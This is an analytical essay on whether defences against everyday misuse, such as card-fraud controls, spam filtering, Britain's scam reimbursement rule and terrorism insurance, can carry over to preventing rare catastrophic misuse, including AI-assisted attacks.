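# Whether Defences Against Everyday Misuse Can Prevent Catastrophic Misuse

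## The argument and the conditions it turns on

Societies tolerate a great deal of deliberate misuse, such as card fraud, spam and sellers who take money and ship nothing, because banks, insurers, marketplaces and neighbours keep the damage bearable. It is much less clear whether the same arrangements could protect people from a rare attack that kills thousands. When a bank's defences fail, it can refund the stolen payment and absorb the loss, but a city has no comparable way to absorb a mass-casualty attack.

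*Everyday misuse* here means frequent misuse that does limited harm each time, such as spam, card fraud or account theft. *Catastrophic misuse* means rare, deliberate misuse that kills many people or does damage on a comparable scale. A gunman may kill ten people and an engineered pandemic might kill millions, so a claim about catastrophic misuse needs to specify the scale of harm. A *resilience mechanism* is an arrangement that limits, absorbs or repairs harm and improves with experience. The four that matter most here are insurance, reputation systems, abuse teams and social norms.

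AI developers face everyday and catastrophic misuse through the same product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though systematic data on their prevalence remain thin. They report no comparable record of harm from AI-assisted biological weapons, but note that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Evidence of how well a developer stops scammers is therefore much easier to get than evidence of how well it stops would-be mass killers, and people disagree about how much success against scammers shows about preventing mass killings.

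### How the four mechanisms limit harm

Insurance spreads a loss over many policyholders, and it can also make losses rarer. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. Their summary, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, describes how insurers charge careful customers less (often 20 per cent less for a car with an antitheft transmitter), send engineers to inspect landfills, pool data to learn which precautions work, and supervise repairs after a loss. Insurers rely on claims to do all of this, and an insurer that sees few claims has little information for setting prices. Critics reply that most of these measures only offset the carelessness that insurance encourages, which would make the net gain in safety smaller than it appears.

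A reputation system collects reports of how people behaved and shows them to whoever might deal with them next, as when eBay buyers rate a seller. It works on sellers who want more sales. Suppose a seller can take a buyer's $20 and ship nothing, or spend $5 on shipping and keep $15. Buyers return next month only if he delivered, and next month is his last in business, so he will cheat then and keep the full $20. Let *d* be the value he places today on a dollar next month. Cheating now earns him $20 and delivering now is worth 15 + 20*d*, so he does better by delivering whenever *d* is above 1/4. Ratings do little to deter a seller who is about to quit, because his *d* is zero, or one who can reopen under a new name, because he loses nothing by cheating.

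An abuse team is the staff and software a company uses to find, investigate and remove users who break its rules. The software flags suspicious accounts, such as those that send a burst of identical messages, and investigators look at the unclear cases. The company then closes the accounts it judges abusive and uses what it has learned to adjust the software. An abuser whose account is closed loses time and money even if he comes back under another name. The company can also use mistakes, such as a spam message that got through or an innocent customer locked out, as examples for the next version of the filter. Spam filters become good because the large volume of spam provides many examples to learn from.

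Social norms are informal rules that people keep partly because they expect others to keep them and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. One hypothesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) is that cooperative norms emerge in close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Robert Ellickson (1986) studied such a group in Shasta County, California, by asking landowners about straying cattle. All of them had found someone else's livestock on their land at least once. Victims usually regarded the loss of grass as trivial if the owner fetched the animals within a day or two, and neighbours mostly settled these matters without legal action. The grass would grow back, and the neighbours would still be living near each other the next year. Bulls worried people much more, and two of Ellickson's informants had barely escaped being gored.

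### The sceptical argument

Set out as premises, the case against relying on these mechanisms runs like this:

1. They need many events to learn from.
2. They need losses that somebody can repair.
3. They need offenders who return, or who care about future dealings.
4. They need a public that tolerates some failures, because none of them stops everything.
5. Catastrophic misuse meets few of these conditions. Serious attempts are rare, nobody can compensate the dead, the attacker may expect to die or may need only one success, and no public would accept a steady trickle of massacres as the price of a convenient system.
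6. Success against everyday misuse therefore does not carry over to catastrophic misuse.

Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an early version of the argument in its most extreme form. He wrote that trial and error cannot work against existential risks because there is no opportunity to learn from the error, and that institutions and moral norms developed in response to other dangers may not work either. But he meant risks of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. An attack that kills 10,000 people is horrific, but governments survive it and can rebuild their defences afterwards. The premise that societies cannot learn from error is therefore absolute only for existential catastrophes. They can learn from smaller ones, but only after suffering some. Bostrom also allows that milder versions of a disaster can be informative, as small meteor impacts help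 scientists estimate the odds of large ones, though he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

In a related argument about AI policy, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that regulatory proposals in the United States and Europe mainly target immediate harms and largely neglect rare, extreme ones. He does not expect the market to address these harms, because developers do not bear the cost of harms spread across a whole society. He wants regulators to anticipate such events and give worst cases more weight when comparing costs and benefits.

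The premise about repeat offenders looks like the weakest of the four when applied to catastrophic misuse. It describes the final act well, but an attacker may first spend months buying materials, opening accounts and talking to people, when he has a lot to lose from a closed account or a curious supplier. Everyday defences might have some effect on him during that time, regardless of how well they work on the day of the attack.

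### The opposing argument

A defender of everyday defences can grant that catastrophic misuse differs in all these ways and still think the sceptic has drawn too strong a conclusion:

1. Everyday defences raise the cost of every attack. An identity check gets in the way of a terrorist who needs money and materials as well as of a thief.
2. They produce warning signals, because staff who look for small abuses sometimes come across people planning something worse.
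3. They catch incompetent attackers, who may be most of the people who try.
4. They build institutions, such as trained investigators and reporting channels, that governments and companies can later turn to worse threats.
5. A society with good everyday defences is therefore safer from catastrophic misuse than one without them, even if those defences would never be enough alone.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of a position close to this. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommended resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They returned to the point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson that the institute also published. They argue that nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities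 out of general circulation, relies on a single chokepoint, and that one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo it. Resilience spreads the defences across society. Their main precedent is computer security. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who report flaws, without restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

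This precedent is weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse than it first appears, because it met the conditions that the sceptic says defences need to succeed. Attacks on computers were plentiful, much of the loss was money and downtime, and the industry could survive repeated failures while it learned.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about biological attacks is more relevant, because it does not depend on a long record of past attacks. An attacker has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Defenders can intervene at these steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But DNA screening is a targeted barrier against a known danger, more like explosives controls than insurance or seller ratings, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses "resilience" broadly enough to cover both kinds of defence.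 A reader could accept everything in the essay about biology and still doubt that good fraud prevention is much evidence that catastrophic misuse can be prevented.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports the claim about institutions, suggesting that near-term work on managing AI harms builds knowledge of how to manage them before greater risks arrive. That seems plausible, particularly for skills such as investigating an incident or passing a warning to the right person, but it is still mostly a forecast. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context.

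### What a 99.9 per cent block rate achieves

Some of this disagreement is about numbers. Suppose a defence stops 99.9 per cent of attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If criminals attempt a million frauds of $200 each, about 1,000 succeed and the bank refunds $200,000, or 20 cents per attempt, which most banks would be very happy with.

If the same defence faces 1,000 attempts at an attack that would kill 10,000 people, one succeeds on average. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent.

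A thousand serious attempts is a lot, though, and the result depends heavily on that number.

| Serious attempts | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 100,000 |

If ten people make a serious attempt over some period, the defence holds the risk to about 1 per cent. So rarity cuts both ways. It deprives defenders of experience, as the sceptic points out, and it is also the main thing keeping people alive. (It has the further awkward effect that nobody could measure a block rate of 99.9 per cent from ten attempts.)

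Discouraging attempts can also reduce the risk as much as blocking more of them. If a defence blocks 99.9 per cent of attempts, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance that at least one succeeds to 9.5 per cent. Raising the block rate to 99.99 per cent has the same effect if the number of attempts stays at 1,000. To hold the risk from 1,000 attempts to 1 per cent by blocking alone, a defence would have to stop 99.999 per cent of them.

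An average block rate can mislead when attackers differ in skill. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 attackers are incompetent and always fail, while the other ten each succeed one time in ten. The overall block rate is still 99.9 per cent, with an average of one success, but a defender who counts the 990 failures as victories will greatly overrate a system that skilled attackers beat 10 per cent of the time. If a better tool then makes ten of the incompetent attackers as capable as the skilled ones, the average rises to two successes with the same number of attackers. This is the worry about *uplift*, the additional harm someone can do with an AI system compared with the other means available. Catching incompetent attackers is useful if they would otherwise have had some chance of succeeding or would have improved with practice.

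It is also generous to assume that attacks are independent of one another, because attackers read the news and will copy a method that has worked once until someone closes the gap.

### Preventing, limiting and recovering

People who say that a defence "works" may mean that it prevents an attack, makes the attack smaller, or helps the victims recover. Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others.

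Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, draw a similar distinction between avoidance, defence and remedy. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive e-mails to a company's staff in order to steal sensitive files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example if the company hides its employees' contact details or the state credibly threatens punishment. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through staff training and tight limits on who can open the files. Remedy reduces the damage once the criminal has gained access, for example by planting false documents among the real ones. Avoidance and successful defence both count as prevention in the sense used here, and a defence that only partly succeeds limits the harm.

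Bengio and colleagues list measures for each stage of a biological attack: DNA-order screening and customer checks to prevent it; early detection networks, contact tracing and quarantine while it is under way; and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics to speed recovery. How much the later measures can do depends on the weapon. A bomb causes most of its deaths instantly, so defence depends almost entirely on prevention. A contagious disease takes weeks to spread, and a government that notices it early may save most of the people it would otherwise have killed. In the worked example, a response that cut the toll of each successful attack from 10,000 deaths to 1,000 would reduce average deaths tenfold but leave the 63 per cent chance of an attack unchanged.

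The four mechanisms also do different jobs. Reputation and norms act mainly before the deed, by giving people reasons not to do it, and have little effect on someone who has stopped caring what others think. An abuse team can prevent an attack if it closes the account in time, but against spam it mostly limits harm, since the first messages have often arrived before anyone notices the pattern. Insurance prevents some harm through its prices and inspections, and otherwise it pays for recovery. A bank that fully reimburses its customers after card theft has shown that it is good at recovery, but its refunds don't show how many thefts it prevented.

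## Payment fraud and spam: defences that rely on losses being reversible

Payment fraud is probably the best evidence for relying on everyday defences. Thieves attack cards and bank accounts millions of times a year, banks stop many of these attacks, and most card customers get their money back when a theft succeeds. Because victims can be repaid, banks can let some fraud through and learn from it.

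### What happens when a thief uses a stolen card

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to order headphones for £158 from an online shop. The shop's bank passes the request through a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank's software has a fraction of a second to estimate the chance of fraud from details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the cardholder's recent spending. The bank approves the payment, declines it, or asks for more proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode sent to the cardholder's phone.

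Declining honest customers is expensive too. Let *L* be the cost of a missed fraud, *c* the cost of a false alarm in lost fees and irritated customers, and *p* the estimated probability of fraud. Declining a purchase makes sense when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* is above *c*/(*c* + *L*). If *L* is £158 and *c* is £5, the threshold is about 3 per cent. A sensible bank therefore knowingly approves many purchases with a 1 or 2 per cent risk of fraud.

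If the bank approves this one, the shop ships the headphones. Some days later the cardholder sees the charge and disputes it. Her bank refunds her and, where the network's rules allow, files a *chargeback*, which takes the payment back from the shop through the shop's bank. The shop can contest this with evidence, such as proof that the real cardholder received the goods, and the network settles any remaining disagreement.

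The thief still has the headphones, though. In a *reversal*, the money comes back from whoever took it, while in *compensation*, someone else pays. A chargeback is a reversal if the shop committed the fraud, but it usually makes an honest shop compensate the cardholder.

### Who pays, and why that improves detection

US law caps a credit-card customer's liability for unauthorised purchases at $50. Debit-card customers have the same cap if they report a lost card within two business days of noticing, but may owe up to $500 if they take longer. Someone who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose whatever the thief takes after that. Visa and Mastercard usually waive the $50. In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank can charge the customer at most £35, unless the customer acted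 fraudulently or with gross negligence.

The card networks' rules then divide the loss between banks and shops. The issuing bank usually bears the loss from fraud in a shop with a chip reader. Online, the shop usually bears it unless the issuing bank authenticated the buyer. Since October 2015 the networks in the United States have charged most counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side had not adopted chips, which gave shops a reason to buy new terminals. European law requires *strong customer authentication*, a check that combines two kinds of proof such as a password and a phone, but lets payment firms skip it for low-risk payments. A firm that skips the check likewise takes on liability for any unauthorised payment, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB).

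Whoever bears the loss has a reason to pay for better detection. Suppose a bank's customers spend £10 billion a year on their cards and thieves take 5.7p of every £100, the current British rate. If the bank bears the resulting £5.7 million loss, software that prevents a fifth of the fraud saves it £1.14 million a year. If customers bore the loss, the bank would gain mainly goodwill from the software.

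Refunds also produce the data that the software needs, because customers report fraud promptly when reporting gets their money back.

### How much card fraud remains

Card fraud losses in the UK came to £594.9 million in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which is based on data from the trade body's member banks. This is the 5.7p per £100 cited above, down from 8.4p in 2016. Over the past decade the average loss per case fell from £410 to £158, while the number of cases rose to a record 3.78 million. UK Finance attributes part of the change to one-time passcodes. Criminals now trick people into revealing the codes, but they get less money each time.

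Rates elsewhere are of the same order of magnitude. The Nilson Report (2026), a trade publication, puts worldwide losses at 6.4 cents per $100 in 2024. Its press release, carried by the Mammoth Times (2026), gives the United States 26 per cent of card spending and 42 per cent of losses, which implies an American rate of about 10 cents per $100. Figures in AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* imply a rate of 7.2 cents per $100 for Australian cards in the year to June 2025. The EBA and ECB report 3.3 cents per €100 for cards in the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024. These sources use different methods, so small differences between countries may not be meaningful.

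Some of these defences do prevent harm before it happens. Counterfeit-card fraud in the UK fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, continuing a decline that began in 2008 and that UK Finance credits to the spread of chips. Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. This comparison was not an experiment, but banks are supposed to skip the check mainly when the risk is low, so the true benefit may well be larger. A chip works as well on a thief's first attempt as on later ones, and its protection does not depend on refunds.

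British banks stopped only 70p of every £1 of unauthorised fraud that criminals attempted in 2025. A defence that stopped the same share of attempts at mass killing would almost certainly fail to stop at least one in ten attempts.

### How the industry contained spam

Each spam message does so little harm that the recipient can just delete it, and hardly anyone needs compensating. Mail providers can therefore make a huge number of mistakes, and they have built several layers of defence through trial and error.

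When a server tries to deliver a message, the email provider checks the server's address against blocklists, such as the Spamhaus Project's, and against its own record of how often recipients have marked that sender's mail as junk. It can refuse a sender with a bad record before the message arrives. Spammers got round this by forging other people's addresses, so the industry added authentication. Under SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Since February 2024 Google has required all three from anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. A spammer who buys his own domain can pass all these checks, but he then has to build a reputation under that name, and he will lose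 it once people complain.

Filters then examine the message itself. Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) popularised the statistical approach, using word counts from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a word appears in 2 per cent of spam but only 0.01 per cent of legitimate mail. A message containing that word is spam with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.0001), or 99.5 per cent. Graham's filter combined the strongest clues in each message. Modern filters use more elaborate models and train on millions of messages that users have marked as junk or moved out of the junk folder.

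Every layer also makes spam less profitable. For the 2008 study *Spamalytics*, Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated part of Storm, a network of hijacked home computers, and changed the links in its spam to lead to a copy of the advertised pharmacy that recorded attempted purchases but took no money. Over 26 days they tracked about 348 million pharmacy messages, which produced 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700 in total, or one purchase for every 12.4 million messages. Sending the messages would have cost about $28,000 at the rumoured market price of $80 per million, so the campaign probably made sense only for the people who ran Storm themselves. Twenty-eight purchases from a single network give only a rough estimate, but the margin looks thin enough for modest extra costs to matter.

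In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues looked for where extra costs would hurt spammers most. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, traced the domains and servers behind them, and made more than 100 test purchases of drugs, replica goods and software. Three banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer could replace a blocked domain within minutes for a few dollars, but took much longer to find a new bank willing to process card payments. A follow-up by Damon McCoy and colleagues (2012) found that complaints from trademark owners to the card networks led banks to close sellers' accounts, which badly disrupted some of the sellers.

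The bottleneck existed because the pharmacies wanted ordinary customers to pay by card, so they depended on card networks with rules about fraud and disputes. A criminal who collects cryptocurrency doesn't need a merchant account.

The security company Kaspersky classed about 47 per cent of the world's e-mail as spam in 2024, and Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam. Phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up a password or making a payment, is a more serious problem in 2026. Bulk spam is easy to recognise partly because many messages share the same wording, but a language model can write a different message for each target. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54 per cent of recipients clicked a link in e-mails that an AI system had researched and written. The rate was the same for e-mails by human experts and 12 per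 cent for generic phishing e-mails, and models have improved greatly since then.

BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, reports in its foreword to the UK Finance publication that phishing attempts rose 140 per cent in 2025 across nine British institutions. It is hard to tell how much of that is due to AI. Sender reputation and authentication still work against a well-written message. But one phishing e-mail that gets through can cost its victim far more than a spam message, especially if it leads to a bank transfer.

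### Payments that nobody can recall

Bank transfers normally have no chargeback. In *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, criminals persuade the victim to send the money himself, for example to a fake investment fund. The bank's authentication does little to stop this, because the real customer is making the payment. If reversibility matters as much as it seems to for cards, transfers should fare worse against fraud than cards do. European data for 2024 only partly support this.

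| European Economic Area, 2024 | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud as a share of value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
| Fraud as a share of the number of payments | 0.015% | 0.002% |
| Average fraudulent payment | €76 | €2,155 |
| Share of losses borne by users | 38% | 85% |

Fraud is much rarer on transfers than on cards, so irreversible payments do not attract more fraud, at least in these figures from the EBA and ECB. Part of the gap exists because companies move huge legitimate sums by transfer and banks apply strong authentication to more of these payments. But the average fraudulent transfer is 28 times larger than the average card fraud, and the customer usually bears the loss. Irreversibility therefore seems to make each failure worse rather than make failures more common.

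Instant transfers are a closer comparison, since they leave banks even less time to recall the money. The evidence on them is mixed. In the EU countries with full data, the number of instant transfers rose 98 per cent over the three years to 2024, and the number of fraudulent ones rose 175 per cent. But the value of the fraud grew more slowly than the value of the payments, and the average fraudulent instant transfer was less than half the size of an ordinary one.

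Customers' share of card losses also varies widely between countries. Payment firms bore more than 80 per cent of card losses in Ireland, while customers bore most of them in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania. Compensation depends on law and practice as well as on the technology.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British law has required payment firms to refund most victims of domestic APP fraud, in which people are tricked into transferring money, normally within five business days and up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Before the change, the receiving bank had generally paid nothing, even though it had opened the account that the criminals used. The rule excludes international transfers and cryptocurrency transactions, as Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains, and firms can refuse to refund customers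 who were particularly careless.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned an outside evaluation. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared scams in the rule's first year with those in April to December 2023, using data from firms that handle 95 per cent of the relevant payments. The value of scams fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, and the share of losses refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. (A summary of the regulator's own data, Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), gives 88 per cent, but counts only losses that the rule covers.)

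The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. The best evidence that it caused the fall comes from comparing firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. Some of that difference could be regression to the mean, since firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. But the interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm's chief executive ordered a review of its fraud controls because of the new liability, and the firm added machine-learning models, payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money.

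UK Finance's figures look worse, with APP losses up 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so the evaluation cannot yet show whether those scams have fallen.

Criminals may also have moved to international transfers, which the rule does not cover. Losses on these rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics put the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole international increase, and slower scams have fallen in line with the rest, the range becomes a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The firm still thinks the benefit is probably positive, because scams would otherwise have grown. That judgement seems reasonable, but nobody measured how scams would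 have changed without the rule.

The scheme gets little money back from thieves. Victims' banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of the claims that qualified for refunds, and the rest of what victims received was compensation.

### Large thefts of cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency comes closest to a payment system with no reversals. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, and no bank or card network could reverse the transfer. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve large transfers. They altered the code so that Bybit's staff saw a routine transaction while approving one that gave the thieves control of a wallet.

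Bybit's customers nevertheless lost nothing. The exchange replaced the missing ether within about three days through loans, purchases and large deposits, and kept paying withdrawals. Two months later its chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that other firms had frozen about 4 per cent of the stolen money and that investigators had lost track of about 28 per cent. Almost none of the theft had been reversed, and customers were fortunate that Bybit could afford to cover the loss. When the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014 after losing several hundred thousand bitcoins, its creditors waited about ten years for the main repayments.

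Even these payments can sometimes be reversed. In 2016 a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, whose rules happened to lock up the stolen coins for several weeks. That gave most of Ethereum's users time to agree on a change to the shared ledger that returned the money. A minority refused and kept the old ledger running as a separate currency. Reversal requires a delay and an authority that people will follow, and Bybit's thieves left little time to act.

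A few thefts also account for much of the loss. The analysis company Chainalysis put cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at about $3.4 billion, and the Bybit theft alone made up more than two fifths of that. A bank can predict next year's card fraud losses quite well from this year's because millions of small cases average out, but an exchange can't predict its theft losses this way.

### Whether refunds make people careless

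Protection against a loss can weaken someone's incentive to avoid it, which economists call *moral hazard*. Critics of the British rule raised this worry before it came in, and Payment Expert (2026) reported that some now dismiss the scheme as an "expensive refund mechanism". There is little sign so far that customers have become careless. Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, and 0.5 per cent because they concluded that the customer had invented the scam. But some firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove and that they suspect more false claims than they can show. Only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so the effect could grow as the rule becomes better known.

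The incentives of companies outside banking may matter more. About 66 per cent of APP fraud cases start online, and the social media companies and marketplaces involved have no general duty to refund the victims. UK Finance argues that they should share the cost. Banks would benefit from that, but the argument has some merit, because the rule gave banks a reason to stop scams without changing the incentives of many of the companies that carry the scammers' adverts.

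Compensation can therefore weaken one party's incentive to be careful while strengthening another's. In Britain, the firms that gained an incentive to prevent fraud also had the data and the power to stop payments, and the evidence so far suggests that their efforts outweighed any carelessness among customers. Liability gives companies less incentive to prevent enormous losses, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt a company before it had paid most of the claims.

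### Why filters need frequent, survivable failures

Banks train fraud models on mistakes that somebody reports. If a clue appears in 20 per cent of frauds, a bank with a million confirmed cases can estimate that share to within about 0.1 percentage points. With ten cases, the margin of error is about 25 points either way, so the bank could hardly tell a useful clue from a coincidence. Criminals also change their methods, so the bank needs a steady supply of new cases as well as a large archive. Late reports are less useful, and while a bank learns about a stolen card within days, it may not hear about an investment scam until the criminals have moved on to another scheme.

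The bank's threshold for declining payments works because each loss is survivable. If a fraudulent payment loses the bank £158 and a false alarm costs £5, the bank declines payments with more than a 3 per cent chance of fraud. For an attack that kills 10,000 people, a fairly low valuation of the lives lost is £10 billion. If each false alarm costs £5,000 because the police have to investigate, the threshold falls to one in two million. No model trained on a handful of past attacks can estimate a probability that small, and investigators who tried to follow the rule would have to pursue an enormous number of harmless people.

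When a bank declines a payment, it often never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent, so a strict filter leaves it with less evidence to learn from. In a 2015 talk, Michael Manapat, then at the payments company Stripe, described one solution, which is to let through a small random sample of the payments the model would block and see how many turn out to be fraudulent. The company loses a little money but can measure accurately how well the model works. Nobody could run that test on people suspected of planning a massacre, because any resulting deaths could not be reversed.

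## Terrorism and nuclear insurance: what insurers do when a loss could be ruinous

A bank can tolerate some card fraud because no single theft threatens it, but an insurer that covers office towers against terrorism could lose more in one attack than it has earned in decades. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers mostly refused to cover terrorism because of this risk, and the federal government had to intervene to get them to offer that coverage again.

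### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance works best when insurers cover many similar, independent risks, can estimate the probability of a loss, and know the limit on the worst loss. Suppose a company insures 100,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and each house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year. The company expects 100 fires a year, costing $30 million in total, or $300 per policy. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 fires, so a company with enough money to pay for 130 will almost never run out.

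Now suppose that all the houses stand on one fault line, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that an earthquake destroys them all. The average loss is still $30 million a year, but it comes as a single bill for $30 billion. A century of $300 premiums would raise only $3 billion. The company would also struggle to tell whether $300 was the right price. If the true chance were 1 in 300, the premium would be less than a third of what it should be, yet the company would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no earthquake in its first 30 years.

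According to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), private insurers cope well with harms that have identifiable victims and measurable losses. The state often has to help insure against disasters on the scale of a nuclear accident, sometimes as the *reinsurer* (an insurer of insurers) of last resort.

Insurers also need many past claims to set discounts for careful customers. Suppose an insurer knows from many past factory fires that sprinklers costing $4,000 a year cut a factory's expected fire losses by $6,000. It can then charge $5,000 less to factories that have them, which leaves both sides $1,000 better off. It can also refuse to pay if the owner has switched the sprinklers off.

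### The withdrawal of terrorism cover

Before September 2001, American commercial policies generally covered terrorism, often because they didn't exclude it. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the US Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers reimbursed about two thirds of this. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and most state regulators had approved the exclusions by early 2002.

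Insurers learned from the 9/11 attacks and stopped selling terrorism cover. *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026), a history in the trade magazine Insurance Journal, gives their reasons. Past attacks were too few to provide much data, terrorists choose their targets deliberately, and one attack can hit many policyholders at once with very severe losses. Terrorism therefore failed all the usual tests of an insurable risk.

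Banks often won't lend for a large building without terrorism cover, so Congress feared that construction would stall. In November 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

### How the government and insurers divide a loss

The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on broadly the same terms as their other cover. It doesn't set the price, and customers can decline the cover. In exchange, the government pays part of the losses from any act that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism, if the industry's insured losses from such acts reach $200 million in the year. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest.

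An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a $3 billion loss would pay the first $200 million as its deductible. The government would pay 80 per cent of the remaining $2.8 billion, or $2.24 billion, and the insurer would pay the other $560 million. The insurer would bear $760 million in total, about a quarter of the loss. A well-capitalised company could survive that, though it would be a terrible year.

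If this were the only certified loss that year, the Treasury would then have to collect 140 per cent of what it had paid, about $3.1 billion, through surcharges on commercial policyholders across the country. Recoupment becomes partly discretionary only for much larger losses (the threshold for 2026 is $58.7 billion).

Total payments stop at $100 billion a year. Neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything above that cap, so victims would need Congress to vote more money. The gaps in cover are also largest for the weapons that could kill the most people. Insurers that exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage from their ordinary cover may also exclude it from terrorism cover, and many do. The main exception is workers' compensation insurance, which state law requires to cover these causes. Brokers told the Federal Insurance Office that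 terrorism cover for such damage is becoming easier to find, but reinsurance for it remains scarce.

The federal terrorism insurance programme expires at the end of 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a bill to extend it to 2034. The bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million from 2029 and set deadlines for the Treasury to decide on certification (Congressional Record, 2026). On 28 September the Senate passed a different bill, which would also extend the programme to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House still had to act before a renewal could become law, and Newsroom America listed a vote on the terrorism insurance bill for the second week of December.

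### Whether the programme improved security

The programme has achieved Congress's main aim. About 75 per cent of policies in the eligible lines include some terrorism insurance, not counting workers' compensation, where the cover is compulsory. But the Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under the programme, so nobody has seen how it would handle a real claim.

There is little evidence that the programme changed security practice. The six questions that Congress set for the Federal Insurance Office's report cover matters such as the availability and price of insurance and the effect on insurers, and none concerns guards, barriers or building design. The programme may still have had an effect, but its design gives few reasons to expect a large one.

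Terrorism cover is too cheap for a discount to matter much. Since 2003 it has made up between 1 and 2 per cent of premiums in the eligible lines. A business that pays $100,000 a year for insurance might pay $1,000 to $2,000 for the terrorism part, and halving that would save too little to pay for a security guard. The surcharges after an attack would also fall on careful and careless policyholders alike, including those who had declined terrorism cover.

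Protecting one building may also send the attacker to another. The economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani made this argument in 2005 and concluded that owners might spend more on protection than is best for society. Fire is different, because a fire-resistant house also makes the houses next door safer. An insurer that covered a whole street would gain from every fire-resistant house, but one that covered a whole city against terrorism might find that its customers' barriers had only moved the attack. Some security measures do make attacks less likely to succeed anywhere, but an insurer can't learn which ones from a record with no claims.

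Terrorism insurance is also bought by the potential victims. No insurer can offer a terrorist a lower premium for good behaviour.

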